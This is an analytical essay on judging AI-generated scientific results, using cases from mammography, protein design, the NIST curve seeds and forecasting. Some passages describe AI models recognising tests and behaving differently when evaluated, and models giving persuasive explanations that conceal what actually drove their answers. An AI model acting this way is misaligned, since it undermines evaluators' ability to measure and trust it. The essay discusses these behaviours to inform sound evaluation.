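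Duede's other example is weaker. In 2018 researchers trained a network to predict where aftershocks would follow an earthquake. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, compared with 0.583 for an established theory. Duede writes that geophysicists used the network's predictions to improve the theory. But in 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's score with a formula that had two adjustable numbers, while the network had more than 13,000. The geophysicists could therefore have had the same guidance from a model simple enough to understand.

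In medicine, the compromise often works well. In early 2020 researchers at BenevolentAI used the company's software to look for existing drugs that might help people with COVID-19. They suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug, partly because it might stop the virus entering cells. Durán describes another scientist's objection that it might also weaken the body's defences against viruses. Both arguments were reasonable, but neither showed whether patients would benefit. In a British trial, 12% of the 4,148 patients assigned to baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of the 4,008 assigned to usual care alone.

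However, the source of a suggestion matters more than Duede allows when the test can be wrong, as a clinical trial can. Suppose three AI systems each suggest 1,000 treatments, and a trial passes 80% of the treatments that work and 2.5% of those that do not.

| Suggestions that really work | Effective treatments that pass | Useless treatments that pass | Useless share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
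| 50% | 400 | 13 | 3% |
| 10% | 80 | 23 | 22% |
| 1% | 8 | 25 | 76% |

A doctor who reads about one successful trial therefore has good reason to ask how often the system's earlier suggestions worked. If nobody knows, researchers can run another trial. In the last row, 76% of the treatments that pass one trial are useless, but if those treatments were tested again, only about 9% of the ones that passed would be.

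Duede's compromise also requires that someone can run a separate test. Doctors who need a diagnosis today cannot wait for one, and laboratories will never measure most of the protein shapes AlphaFold has predicted.

### Zakharova on collective knowledge

If AlphaFold has predicted a protein's shape and nobody has measured it, do scientists know the shape? Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, argues that three plausible claims conflict here:

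- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory or mechanism that science knows.
- Science cannot know something that no human being has any way of accessing.

Nobody has a general theory of how proteins fold, so if AlphaFold's predictions follow from such a theory, it is inside the network, where no one can read it. Zakharova gives up the third claim. She builds on the philosopher Alexander Bird's view that scientific knowledge belongs to science as an institution rather than to individual minds, so a fact in a library book can be part of it even if nobody currently remembers that fact. Zakharova extends this view to whatever AlphaFold has learned about folding, because scientists have checked its predictions and use them in further research.

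The library is an awkward comparison because anyone can open the book. Zakharova replies that access matters only because humans have so far done the work of science. But her solution also requires AlphaFold to have learned a real principle of protein folding, which she assumes for the sake of argument. The evidence for this is mixed. Experiments by Masters and colleagues with destroyed binding sites suggest that AlphaFold 3 partly relies on familiar patterns. If AlphaFold has learned only useful shortcuts, Zakharova's second claim implies that its untested predictions are not scientific knowledge, however accurate.

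*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* uses two comparisons to argue against the simpler option of dropping the second claim and accepting that a well-tested method can produce knowledge without a known theory behind it. Someone with one ticket in a million-ticket lottery will almost certainly lose, but does not know that the ticket is a loser. A "science guru" who often predicted prize-winning discoveries would not deserve a Nobel Prize for them.

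AlphaFold is only partly like a lottery ticket holder who expects to lose and is usually right. The ticket holder would expect to lose even with the winning ticket, whereas AlphaFold usually predicts a different shape for a protein that has a different shape. The comparison fits better when a mutation makes a protein fall apart and AlphaFold predicts the old shape anyway. In the guru example, whether someone deserves credit for a prediction is confused with whether that person's record is evidence for the next one. A prize committee might reasonably refuse to reward predictions that nobody can explain, but if the guru had been right in 95 of 100 blind tests, a funding agency would be foolish to ignore the next prediction.

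Scientists can often act without settling whether they have knowledge in Zakharova's sense. One of her examples is a project, published in 2023, to find a drug that acts on CDK20, a protein linked to liver cancer. No laboratory had measured the protein's structure, so the researchers used AlphaFold's prediction to design possible drugs. They made seven compounds and, within 30 days of choosing the protein, found one that bound to it. If the predicted structure had been badly wrong, they would probably have lost about a month's work.

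## How AI outputs resemble the earlier cases and how they differ

A missed cancer can kill a patient, a more serious harm than the month of work a laboratory may lose to a wrong protein structure. Swedish researchers therefore tested an AI program that helps read mammograms before relying on it, much as they would have tested a new drug. The program is a neural network, and the radiologists who use it cannot follow how it arrives at its scores.

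### A randomised trial of an AI program

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other group, an AI program gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. According to Lund University, the program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The detection rates in the table come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses.

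| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next, or within two years of the last one. This was the main outcome because a program could find more cancers overall and still miss the fast-growing ones. The investigators had decided in advance that the AI would pass if they could rule out a rate 20% higher than without it. The rate was 12% lower with the AI, and the result was compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI therefore passed narrowly, but the trial did not show that it prevents interval cancers.

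Based on the rates, radiologists with AI found about 75 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the other 64 would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may or may not have helped. Others might never have harmed anyone. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women received unnecessary treatment. Detection is a surrogate for survival, as premature heartbeats were in the CAST trial, although finding a cancer early is much more closely connected to surviving it.

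The trial is still a good model for testing opaque programs, and it produced the kind of evidence London wanted regulators to ask for. It tested radiologists working with the program, not the program alone, and the two can give very different results. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors who could consult GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 76% on written cases. Doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

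### New versions

Lithium carbonate is the same salt today as it was in 1949, so 75 years of evidence all apply to it. The Swedish researchers, by contrast, tested one version of a program, Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). Nearly five years passed between the first woman's enrolment and the publication of the interval-cancer results. A clinic that buys a later version gets a program that nobody has tested in this way. It may well be better, but the older version's record cannot establish that. Developers of general-purpose models replace them every few months, so by the time a trial this long published its results, few people would still use the model it tested.

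Accuracy also varies widely between programs and places. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of programs working alone, covering about 1.2 million examinations. Given one mammogram with cancer and one without, the average program would rate the one with cancer as more suspicious 89% of the time. The paper estimates that in a new screening programme the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 96%. More recent studies did not report better accuracy, though 14 studies are too few to rule out a modest improvement. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) adds that the benefit depends on which program a clinic buys and how the clinic fits it into its work.

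Flu vaccines pose a similar problem. Manufacturers change the strains in them most years, and regulators do not require a new trial that counts infections each time. American estimates of the vaccine's effectiveness have ranged from 19% in 2014–15 to 60% in 2010–11. Health agencies accept this uncertainty partly because they measure the vaccine's effect again every winter. A hospital could similarly test a new version of its software on stored mammograms from women whose later health it knows, then keep counting interval cancers after switching to it.

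### Models that recognise tests

Unlike drugs, current AI models often recognise when they are being tested, as Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This weakens both the randomised trial and the blind test, because both depend on the thing tested behaving the same way afterwards. Hiding the answers, as CASP does, prevents a system from copying them, but the system may still work out that it is being tested.

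Regulators have already dealt with machines that behave differently when tested. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to detect the official emissions test and fully run their pollution controls only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers in West Virginia had found the difference by measuring the exhaust while driving the cars. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas an AI model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

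A model that recognises every test may still behave just as well elsewhere, but its test scores would be the same if it didn't. Checking a random sample of the answers it gives in ordinary use would help, because there is then no test for it to recognise. This works for common faults, but a random sample will probably miss a fault that appears only in rare and important situations.

The mammography program is much less worrying because it receives only images and contains nothing that would let it infer that a trial is under way.

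### Shared flaws

Radiologists read mammograms in pairs because one may notice what the other misses. If each missed 20% of cancers and their mistakes were unrelated, they would both miss only 4%. Two copies of a program that missed 20% would miss the same cancers, so the second reading would add nothing. Radiologists' mistakes also overlap, because some tumours are hard for anyone to see. In the Swedish trial, when two radiologists read the mammograms without AI, about 26% of the cancers still appeared later, though some of these were probably not visible at the time.

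Using a different company's model as the second reader is better, but models with similar training often make similar mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared several hundred language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

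Using a program can also affect the judgment of the person checking its answers. Sánchez cites experiments in which radiologists became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and a trial in which doctors trained in AI's weaknesses still followed its bad advice. In another study, doctors found growths in 28.4% of colonoscopy patients before they began using AI, and in 22.4% when they worked without it afterward. Something else may have changed between the two periods, but the drop is a reason to keep measuring how well doctors do without AI.

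A flaw in a drug can also cause harm everywhere the drug is used. Every thalidomide tablet carried the same danger, so one mistake was repeated thousands of times. But that harm was confined to medicine. The same general-purpose AI model can be used for medicine, bridge design and mathematical proofs, so a flaw in how it handles small probabilities, for example, could affect fields whose experts never discuss their work with each other.

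### Explanations that persuade

Unlike lithium, a language model can be asked why it produced a result, and it will answer at once, often convincingly. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave two early models sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, even when it was wrong. They wrote plausible reasoning for the choice and hardly ever mentioned the pattern that had influenced them.

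People do much the same. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right most often, 40% of the time, and none of them gave its position as a reason.

An explanation can be useful even if it isn't the true one. If a program's explanation for flagging a mammogram is a shadow near the chest wall, a radiologist can look at the shadow and judge it. But unless she knows the shadow was the real reason, she cannot infer that the program would have passed the image without it, so she cannot use the explanation to predict what the program will do with the next patient. The pneumonia researchers needed that kind of prediction when they worried about patients with asthma.

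Fluent explanations also weaken a safeguard that experts use unconsciously. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) say that mathematicians first judge a proof by its "smell". People who lack a feel for the subject usually make superficial blunders as well as deeper errors, and the blunders make a reader suspicious before the deeper errors are found. AI systems learn to produce text that looks like a good proof, and Klowden and Tao note that it can appear flawless while containing a mistake as basic as the claim that all odd numbers are prime. As models improve, such blunders become rarer, but readers then have less warning of the subtle errors that remain. Hardy could partly trust his sense that nobody would have invented Ramanujan's formulas, but he would have had less reason to if a machine had been sending him thousands of inventive formulas.

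### More output than people can check

On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the website where most mathematicians and physicists post their papers before journals review them, limited how much anyone could submit. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the limit a "stopgap" while the organisation works out what to do about AI. Monthly submissions took eight years to roughly double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then only two years to nearly double again, to 40,363 in September 2026. The papers submitted that month also led to almost 9,000 requests for help to arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators.

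Each person may now submit two papers a month and have three under consideration at once, and rejected papers count towards the total. At that rate, one person would need 30 years to post the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in one day. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteers have rather than on how much science people do. She argues that someone working with AI and automated laboratories can go from a question to a result in days, and that this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the answers.

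Avasthi is right that the limit is crude, since it treats five good papers the same as five bad ones. But the site does have too few moderators, and they only check that a submission belongs there and looks like real research. If there are too few people even for that, there are certainly too few to check the proofs.

A shortage of checkers does no direct harm as long as nobody relies on unchecked work. Chemists have long made far more compounds than anyone could test in patients, and the untested ones are not used as medicines. Unchecked papers are a danger because, unlike untested compounds, they are available to everyone at once, including AI systems that will use them in later papers.

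### Questions without timely answers

For some questions, nobody can check an answer before having to act on it. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, explains why tests that rely on expert judgement also fail in such cases. In 1970, grandmasters could have graded a chess program by rating its moves. By the late 1990s, the moves they preferred no longer always won. People can still find the best chess program by having programs play one another, but medicine has no such contest. If a program detects a cancer that no radiologist can see, a test that treats radiologists' opinions as the truth will count the detection as a mistake.

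Manheim doubts that anyone would check whether those patients later developed cancer, which is too pessimistic for mammography. Ciurescu and colleagues accepted only studies that followed apparently healthy women for at least a year, and the Swedish researchers counted cancers for up to two years. But a correct warning about a tumour that took three years to appear would still count as a false alarm. Manheim is more convincing about treatment. If a program recommends an unusual drug and the doctor refuses to give it, nobody will find out whether the program was right unless researchers randomly assign some patients to receive the drug.

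*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes a way to find a system's mistakes without knowing the right answers, by asking it several related questions and checking whether its answers can all be true. For example, once neither player can castle, a chess position and its mirror image are equally good for White, so a program that rates one as winning for White and the other as losing must be wrong about at least one of them.

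They found contradictions of this kind in a strong chess program. In GPT-4's forecasts, some sports records got worse over time, which is impossible because a record stands until someone beats it. An AI system they tested on bail decisions denied one defendant bail, then granted it when they added a serious crime to his record.

Paleka and other colleagues later turned the idea into a score in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), measuring how much money a trader could make from a forecaster's contradictions. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning, when exactly one of them must win. A trader could sell it a bet on each for 60 cents, pay out one dollar on the winning bet, and keep 20 cents whoever wins. Forecasters that lost less this way also tended to prove more accurate once the answers were known. The score is useful because researchers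 can calculate it immediately, even for a question about 2040.

Consistency is still a much weaker test than accuracy. A forecaster that gave every candidate in a two-person race a 50% chance would be consistent but useless. A system's answers can also be consistent because they all rest on the same false assumption. So although a contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, finding none is only weak evidence that the answers are right, and it will probably be weaker still if developers train systems to pass these checks.

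### Keeping AI science legible

In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter considers a later stage, when AI systems make real discoveries in terms that people cannot follow. He thinks AI scientists would have no reason to keep to human concepts, especially if they worked mainly with one another, and that their discoveries could end up "stranded" in a mass of output that no institution can use. He compares them with metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors have used for about 70 years without fully understanding it. Metformin came out of a long series of human steps, from herbal medicine through chemistry and animal studies to clinical trials, so people knew a great deal about it even without understanding its mechanism. An AI discovery might come without those steps or the knowledge they produced.

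People can use a discovery without understanding the theory behind it if they can read the instructions, so Carter goes too far when he writes that people cannot deploy discoveries they cannot interpret. If an AI system specified a molecule and a dose, chemists could make the molecule and doctors could test it in a randomised trial, even if they could not understand the system's reasons for choosing it. Carter's argument is stronger for discoveries that people cannot use without new concepts, such as a theory that changes what physicists think they should measure.

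He does not want research to slow down. He proposes public archives for AI findings, AI systems that explain discoveries instead of making them, and a "translation layer" between human and AI science. The explaining systems would have the weakness that Turpin and colleagues found, since an explanation can be clear and persuasive but wrong.

*A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (Kaiser, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes three responses to a system that predicts well but cannot be understood. Scientists can use its predictions as they are, try to make its inner workings more transparent, or build systems that produce a short mathematical theory instead of a prediction. Kaiser and colleagues prefer the third. Scientists could then test the theory on new data and rely on it without knowing how the system found it. This works only where a short theory exists, and there may not be one for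 problems such as protein folding.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues tested whether people can learn a superhuman system's ideas. They studied AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, which had learned by playing against itself. They extracted patterns from its internal numbers that distinguished positions leading to one plan from those leading to another, and called these patterns concepts. They kept a concept only if it was uncommon in human games and an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero played better after training on examples of it.

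Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated these concepts. Next they saw AlphaZero's moves for those positions, without any explanation in words, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions, though some improved much more than others.

This tested understanding better than asking the players whether the ideas were clear, because they had to apply the ideas to new puzzles. But the study had only four players and no comparison group, so practice with unusual puzzles may explain some of the improvement. An answer also counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's, which is a safe standard in chess but would not be in medicine. And the researchers had chosen concepts that were easy to teach. The experiment shows that people can learn some of what a superhuman system has discovered, but it does not show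 how much they cannot learn.

### Whether the differences are only of degree

Some scientists think that AI makes these problems sharper but raises no new ones. Klowden and Tao describe AI as "a natural evolution of human tools". Kaiser and colleagues point out, much as Peters did, that scientists don't submit measurements of their brain activity with their papers. The cases of the stockings and the diesel cars support this view, since people misreported their reasons and machines behaved differently in tests long before language models existed.

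Klowden and Tao themselves do not fully commit to this argument. They also call it "unprecedented" that someone can now have a finished proof or painting without the thinking that used to produce it. Even a difference of degree can make a safeguard fail. Referees who can check 100 papers a month cannot keep up with 1,000, even if the papers are of the same kind.

How well the older cases apply depends on the system. They apply almost completely to a program that does one task, stays the same for years and cannot recognise a test, so the Swedish researchers lost very little by treating theirs as a drug. For a general-purpose model that can recognise a test, people are a better precedent than drugs. A company knows when its auditors are coming, so the auditors choose which of the year's transactions to examine. Restaurant inspectors arrive without warning. Auditors and inspectors don't have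 to know what anyone was thinking, but they need access to ordinary records or an ordinary day's work. An AI model's developer and its customers hold those records, and outsiders can inspect them only if the holders agree or the law requires it.

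## Working through the decision on an AI output

People often have to decide whether to use an AI system's answer when they have no access to its developer's records. They can work through six questions, roughly in the order in which the older sciences dealt with them:

1. Can someone check the answer without trusting the system that produced it?
2. If not, how has the system done in blind tests on similar questions?
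3. Does the intended use fall within the tested range?
4. What would a mistake cost, and could anyone undo it?
5. Who is watching for failures?
6. Who is looking for the explanation?

The order matters because a good answer to an early question can make the later ones much less important. If anyone can easily check an output, it hardly matters how often the system has been wrong before. The questions lead to very different decisions about a historical puzzle, a batch of new proteins and an invented medical recommendation.

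### The elliptic-curve seeds

Phones and web browsers use elliptic-curve cryptography to confirm that a message comes from whoever claims to have sent it. The method needs a particular curve, which is an equation with fixed coefficients, and the American standards agency NIST published a set of these curves in 2000. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) explains that the designers made each curve by putting an arbitrary number, called a seed, through a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably. The result fixed part of the equation. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation.

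The scrambling was meant to stop anyone from choosing a curve with a secret weakness. But the NSA could have tried an enormous number of seeds until one gave a weak curve. People had reason to suspect this, as Cook (2026) notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, because the agency had put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator. Jerry Solinas, who worked at the NSA, remembered making the seeds from a joke sentence such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and people tried to find it. In 2023 Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, offered a bounty for the sentence.

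In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the employee did not mention the joke and that Claude solved the problem in less than half an hour. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, which someone at the NSA had started from the computer's clock.

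Anyone can check this, because drand48 always produces the same sequence from the same starting number. For example, one can start the generator with 871,696,354, the number of seconds from the start of 1970 to 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and divide its output into blocks of 20 bytes. Most blocks do not give a valid curve, but the 1,842nd does, and it is the seed NIST published for P-256, one of the most widely used curves. Valsorda wrote his own program, which reproduced this seed and nine other published ones.

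The match could hardly be an accident. A seed has 160 binary digits, so there are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and trying 10,000 blocks for each second gives about 6 × 10¹¹ candidates. If a seed had come from somewhere else, the chance of finding it among those candidates would be less than one in a trillion trillion trillion.

So nobody needs to know how often Claude is right or how it found the answer. As with a formal proof, the check depends on a program that other people can write and read. Relying on the source would have worked badly here, because Solinas was in the best position to know and he misremembered.

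The check shows where the seeds came from, but not that the curves are secure. In Valsorda's list, 21 seeds pass every known condition, but only ten of them appear in published standards. He and others do not know why, but suspect a bug or a second use of the same generator. Valsorda argues that even if the NSA picked the ten it wanted, and could choose any second in 1997 and 1998 and any of the first 16 valid seeds, it had only about a billion choices. To expect to find a weak curve among them, it would have needed a secret weakness affecting at least one curve in a billion, and cryptographers have studied these curves for more than 25 years without finding one. The best-known scenario for a backdoor required about a trillion times as many choices. A backdoor is therefore very implausible, though not impossible.

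A mistake would also have done little harm. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) says that readers need not do anything differently, since most researchers already trusted the curves. Valsorda does now recommend the NIST curves over their main rival, but he also has other reasons, including better code for using them.

### OpenAI's protein designs

In November 2026 OpenAI published a test of whether GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, could design small proteins that attach to chosen spots on five human proteins. Many medicines work by attaching to a target this way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding for all five proteins. Faisal's *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (2026) reports that OpenAI's laboratory partner, Onava, made and tested 322 designs, of which 35 (10.9%) bound.

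A source that is wrong 89% of the time can still be useful, because a laboratory can check each design by making it and loses only the price of the test if it fails. How useful the source is depends on how many designs the laboratory has to test before it finds one that works. If each has a 10.9% chance of binding, independently of the others, the chance that 20 designs all fail is 0.891²⁰, or about 10%. A laboratory that tested 20 would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one binder.

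However, the designs' successes were not statistically independent, because some targets were much easier than others. The table assumes that Onava tested about 64 designs for each target.

| Target | Designs that bound | Success rate | Chance of at least one binder in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 | 28% | 99.9% |
| VEGF-A | 8 | 12% | 93% |
| PD-L1 | 5 | 8% | 80% |
| IL-7Rα | 3 | 5% | 61% |
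| TrkA | 1 | 2% | 27% |

The last column averages 72%, which is a better estimate than 90% for a laboratory with a new target, if that target is about equally likely to resemble any of these five. For a target as hard as TrkA, the laboratory would have to test almost 150 designs to have a 90% chance, and that figure is based on a single success.

An earlier experiment with Claude shows the same thing. Vonk (2026), in *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab*, reports that 354 of 1,320 designs bound (27%), but none of the designs for one of the 15 targets did. If each design had an independent 27% chance of binding, at least one target would end up without a binder in only about one experiment in 800, even with only 30 designs per target.

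This also makes average success rates hard to compare. *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares OpenAI's 10.9% with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. But when rates can differ more than tenfold between targets, the average depends heavily on which targets the researchers picked. A fair comparison would test both programs on the same targets.

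The 10.9% success rate also reflects the whole procedure, not GPT-6.2 alone. The model designed the shapes, but a specialised program chose the amino acids, and two others screened the candidates before Onava made any. A laboratory that skipped the screening would be working outside the tested range and could expect fewer successes.

Results on related tasks varied even more. When GPT-6.2 wrote new amino-acid sequences for existing proteins, 85% of its designs for one target bound, but only 8 of 59 (14%) did for another, according to a Taiwanese news report, *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號* (羅, 2026). OpenAI's models are also poor at predicting a whole protein's shape from its sequence. Faisal reports that the company's best internal model scored an average of 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.93 for a specialised program. Biologists therefore can't assume that a model able to design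 proteins can also predict their shapes.

Binding is only an early step towards a medicine. As 羅 notes, researchers have yet to test whether the proteins are stable, whether they also bind to other things, whether they have the intended biological effect and whether they are safe. A design that fails to bind wastes a little money, but one that binds and turns out to be toxic could harm a patient. Drug developers therefore have to ask the six questions again at each step, and the 35 successes provide evidence only for the first.

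### The rule of three

If nobody can check each answer and mistakes do harm, people need to know how often the system fails. Even a perfect record cannot show that it never fails. If a system has no failures in *n* independent tests, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

The rule follows from the calculation for the 20 protein designs. If a system fails at a rate *p*, its chance of passing one test is 1 − *p*, and its chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, this is close to e^(−*np*), which equals 5% when *np* is about 3. A system that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 tests in a row only about one time in 20. So 300 tests without a failure support a rate below 1%, and supporting a rate below 0.01% takes 30,000. If the system fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so 300 tests with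 one failure support only a rate below about 1.6%.

Whether a bound on the failure rate is good enough depends on how often the system will be used. A health service that used it for a million decisions a year would have 10,000 failures at a rate of 1%, and 100 at a rate of 0.01%. Even 100 might be too many if each one killed somebody.

The 95% means that at most one unsafe system in 20 would pass, not that the system has a 95% chance of being safe. If a developer tests one version after another and announces only the version that passes, the guarantee no longer holds. If 14 versions each fail 1% of the time, the chance that at least one passes 300 tests without a failure is slightly better than even. Anyone who relies on the result therefore needs to know how many versions the developer tested.

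The rule also assumes that somebody would have recorded any failure. Edward Lawrie used chloroform 50,000 times without a reported death. The rule would put the death rate below one in 16,000 uses, but only if he left no deaths out.

### When the tests mislead

The bound applies only to questions like those in the tests. Suppose a system never fails on ordinary cases but fails on 40% of unusual cases, which make up 5% of real use. Its true failure rate is 2%. If the testers used only ordinary cases, it would pass all 300 tests and seem to fail less than 1% of the time. It would also pass 30,000 such tests, which would lower the bound to 0.01%, but the true rate would still be 2%.

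Testers can avoid this by choosing cases at random from real use. About 15 of the 300 cases would then be unusual, and the system would have about a 1 in 400 chance of passing them all. But a random sample cannot include conditions that have not arisen yet, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

Tests can also share errors, so that many of them count as only a few. Suppose a tester asks 30 questions in ten wordings each, and the system gets either all ten wordings of a question right or all ten wrong. The 300 tests then amount to 30, which makes the bound 10% instead of 1%.

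Shared errors also matter once a system is in use. Suppose a group of hospitals makes 1,000 decisions a day with a system that fails 0.01% of the time. If the failures are independent, the hospitals will see about one every ten days and can learn from it. But the same average rate could come from a flaw that makes every decision wrong on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. The hospitals would probably see nothing wrong for years, then have 1,000 failures in a single day. A test on 30,000 decisions spread over 30 days would have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure if failures were independent, but only a 0.3% chance of including the day when every decision is wrong.

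### An invented recommendation

The next example and all its numbers are invented. An AI system that is better at medical research than any human expert recommends that healthy people take a certain approved drug daily from age 50 to prevent dementia in their seventies. This would be a superhuman output, meaning an answer that the best experts cannot check by their own judgement because the system outperforms them.

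Nobody can check the recommendation directly without waiting 20 years. Suppose researchers gave the system the designs of 300 drug trials with unpublished results, and it predicted every outcome correctly. By the rule of three, its error rate on such trials is probably below 1%. But none of those trials lasted more than three years, so a harm that took ten years to develop would not have appeared in any of them. The recommendation falls outside the tested range, so health officials cannot use this record to estimate the probability that it is right.

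The officials still have to decide, so suppose they guess there is a 70% chance that the system is right. If it is, 20 of every 1,000 people who take the drug from the age of 50 will avoid dementia. Otherwise the drug has no benefit, and ten of every 1,000 will die early, with the deaths spread evenly over 20 years. The officials could offer the drug to a million people now, or first run a five-year trial in which 50,000 people take it and 50,000 take a placebo.

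| | If the system is right | If the drug is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| A million people start now | 20,000 cases of dementia prevented | 10,000 early deaths |
| Trial first | 15,000 cases prevented | About 2,000 early deaths |

The second row assumes that people who start at 55 get three quarters of the benefit. It also depends on how well the trial can detect harm. If 2% of people this age die within five years without the drug, there would be about 1,000 deaths on the placebo and, if the drug is harmful, 1,125 on the drug. A trial this large would have about a three in four chance of detecting the difference, whereas one with 20,000 people would have less than one in four. If the trial missed the harm, the million would take the drug for 15 years and 7,500 of them would die early. Since the chance of missing it is about one in four, the expected toll is a quarter of 7,500 plus the 125 extra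 deaths in the trial, or about 2,000.

Waiting for the trial therefore leads to 5,000 more cases of dementia if the system is right, and prevents 8,000 deaths if the drug is harmful. If there is a 70% chance that the system is right, waiting leads to an expected 3,500 more cases and prevents an expected 2,400 deaths. The trial is then the better choice for anyone who thinks an early death is at least one and a half times as bad as dementia in old age. If the chance is 95%, an early death would have to be about 12 times as bad.

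The decision depends on a probability for which the officials have no good evidence. That is a strong reason to run the trial, which would replace part of the guess with a measurement. While the trial runs, they could also offer the drug to people with a very high risk of dementia, who have the most to gain.

A five-year trial would miss a harm that starts after ten years, so the researchers should keep following both groups. Explaining how the drug works is also more urgent than explaining the seeds or the proteins, because it might show scientists which harm to look for. Research on prostacyclin, for example, suggested that rofecoxib could be harmful before the trials confirmed it.

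### Staged use and withdrawal

When failures show up quickly, people can begin with a small number of uses and expand as the record grows. They can decide how fast to expand using the rule of three, which holds that after *n* uses without a failure, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. A system at that limit would cause about 30 failures if the next stage had ten times as many uses, and about six if it had twice as many. Going from 300 uses to 30,000 takes two tenfold steps or seven doublings, so a hospital has to weigh the harm that larger steps might cause against the delay in benefit from smaller ones.

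Staging works much less well for slow harms. An anaesthetist can see within a minute that a patient has stopped breathing, but each stage of the dementia drug's rollout would have to last decades to reveal such harms. Officials would have to expand its use before they knew the results of the previous stage, and they could not reverse harm that had already happened.

Before they start, the people in charge should decide what would make them stop, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards. Suppose a hospital expects at most one failure in 1,000 uses and plans a stage of 3,000 uses. At that rate, seven or more failures would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so the hospital could agree to stop at the seventh. If a single failure could kill many people, it should stop at the first.

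Someone who does not profit from the system should make the decision. Merck, for example, explained away the extra heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib and went on selling the drug for years. If outsiders had set a limit in advance, it might have forced a decision much sooner.

Some changes should send a system back to an earlier stage even if nothing has gone wrong. A new version has no record yet, and an old version has no record with a different group of patients when a hospital starts using it on them. A system should also go back if people stop counting its failures, because a lack of reported failures then no longer means anything.

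An institution can stop using an AI system only if it has another method to go back to. European forecasters still run their physical weather model alongside the machine-learned one, so they could return to it the same day. A hospital whose radiologists no longer read mammograms without AI could not switch back that quickly, so it should have them read some without AI every week.
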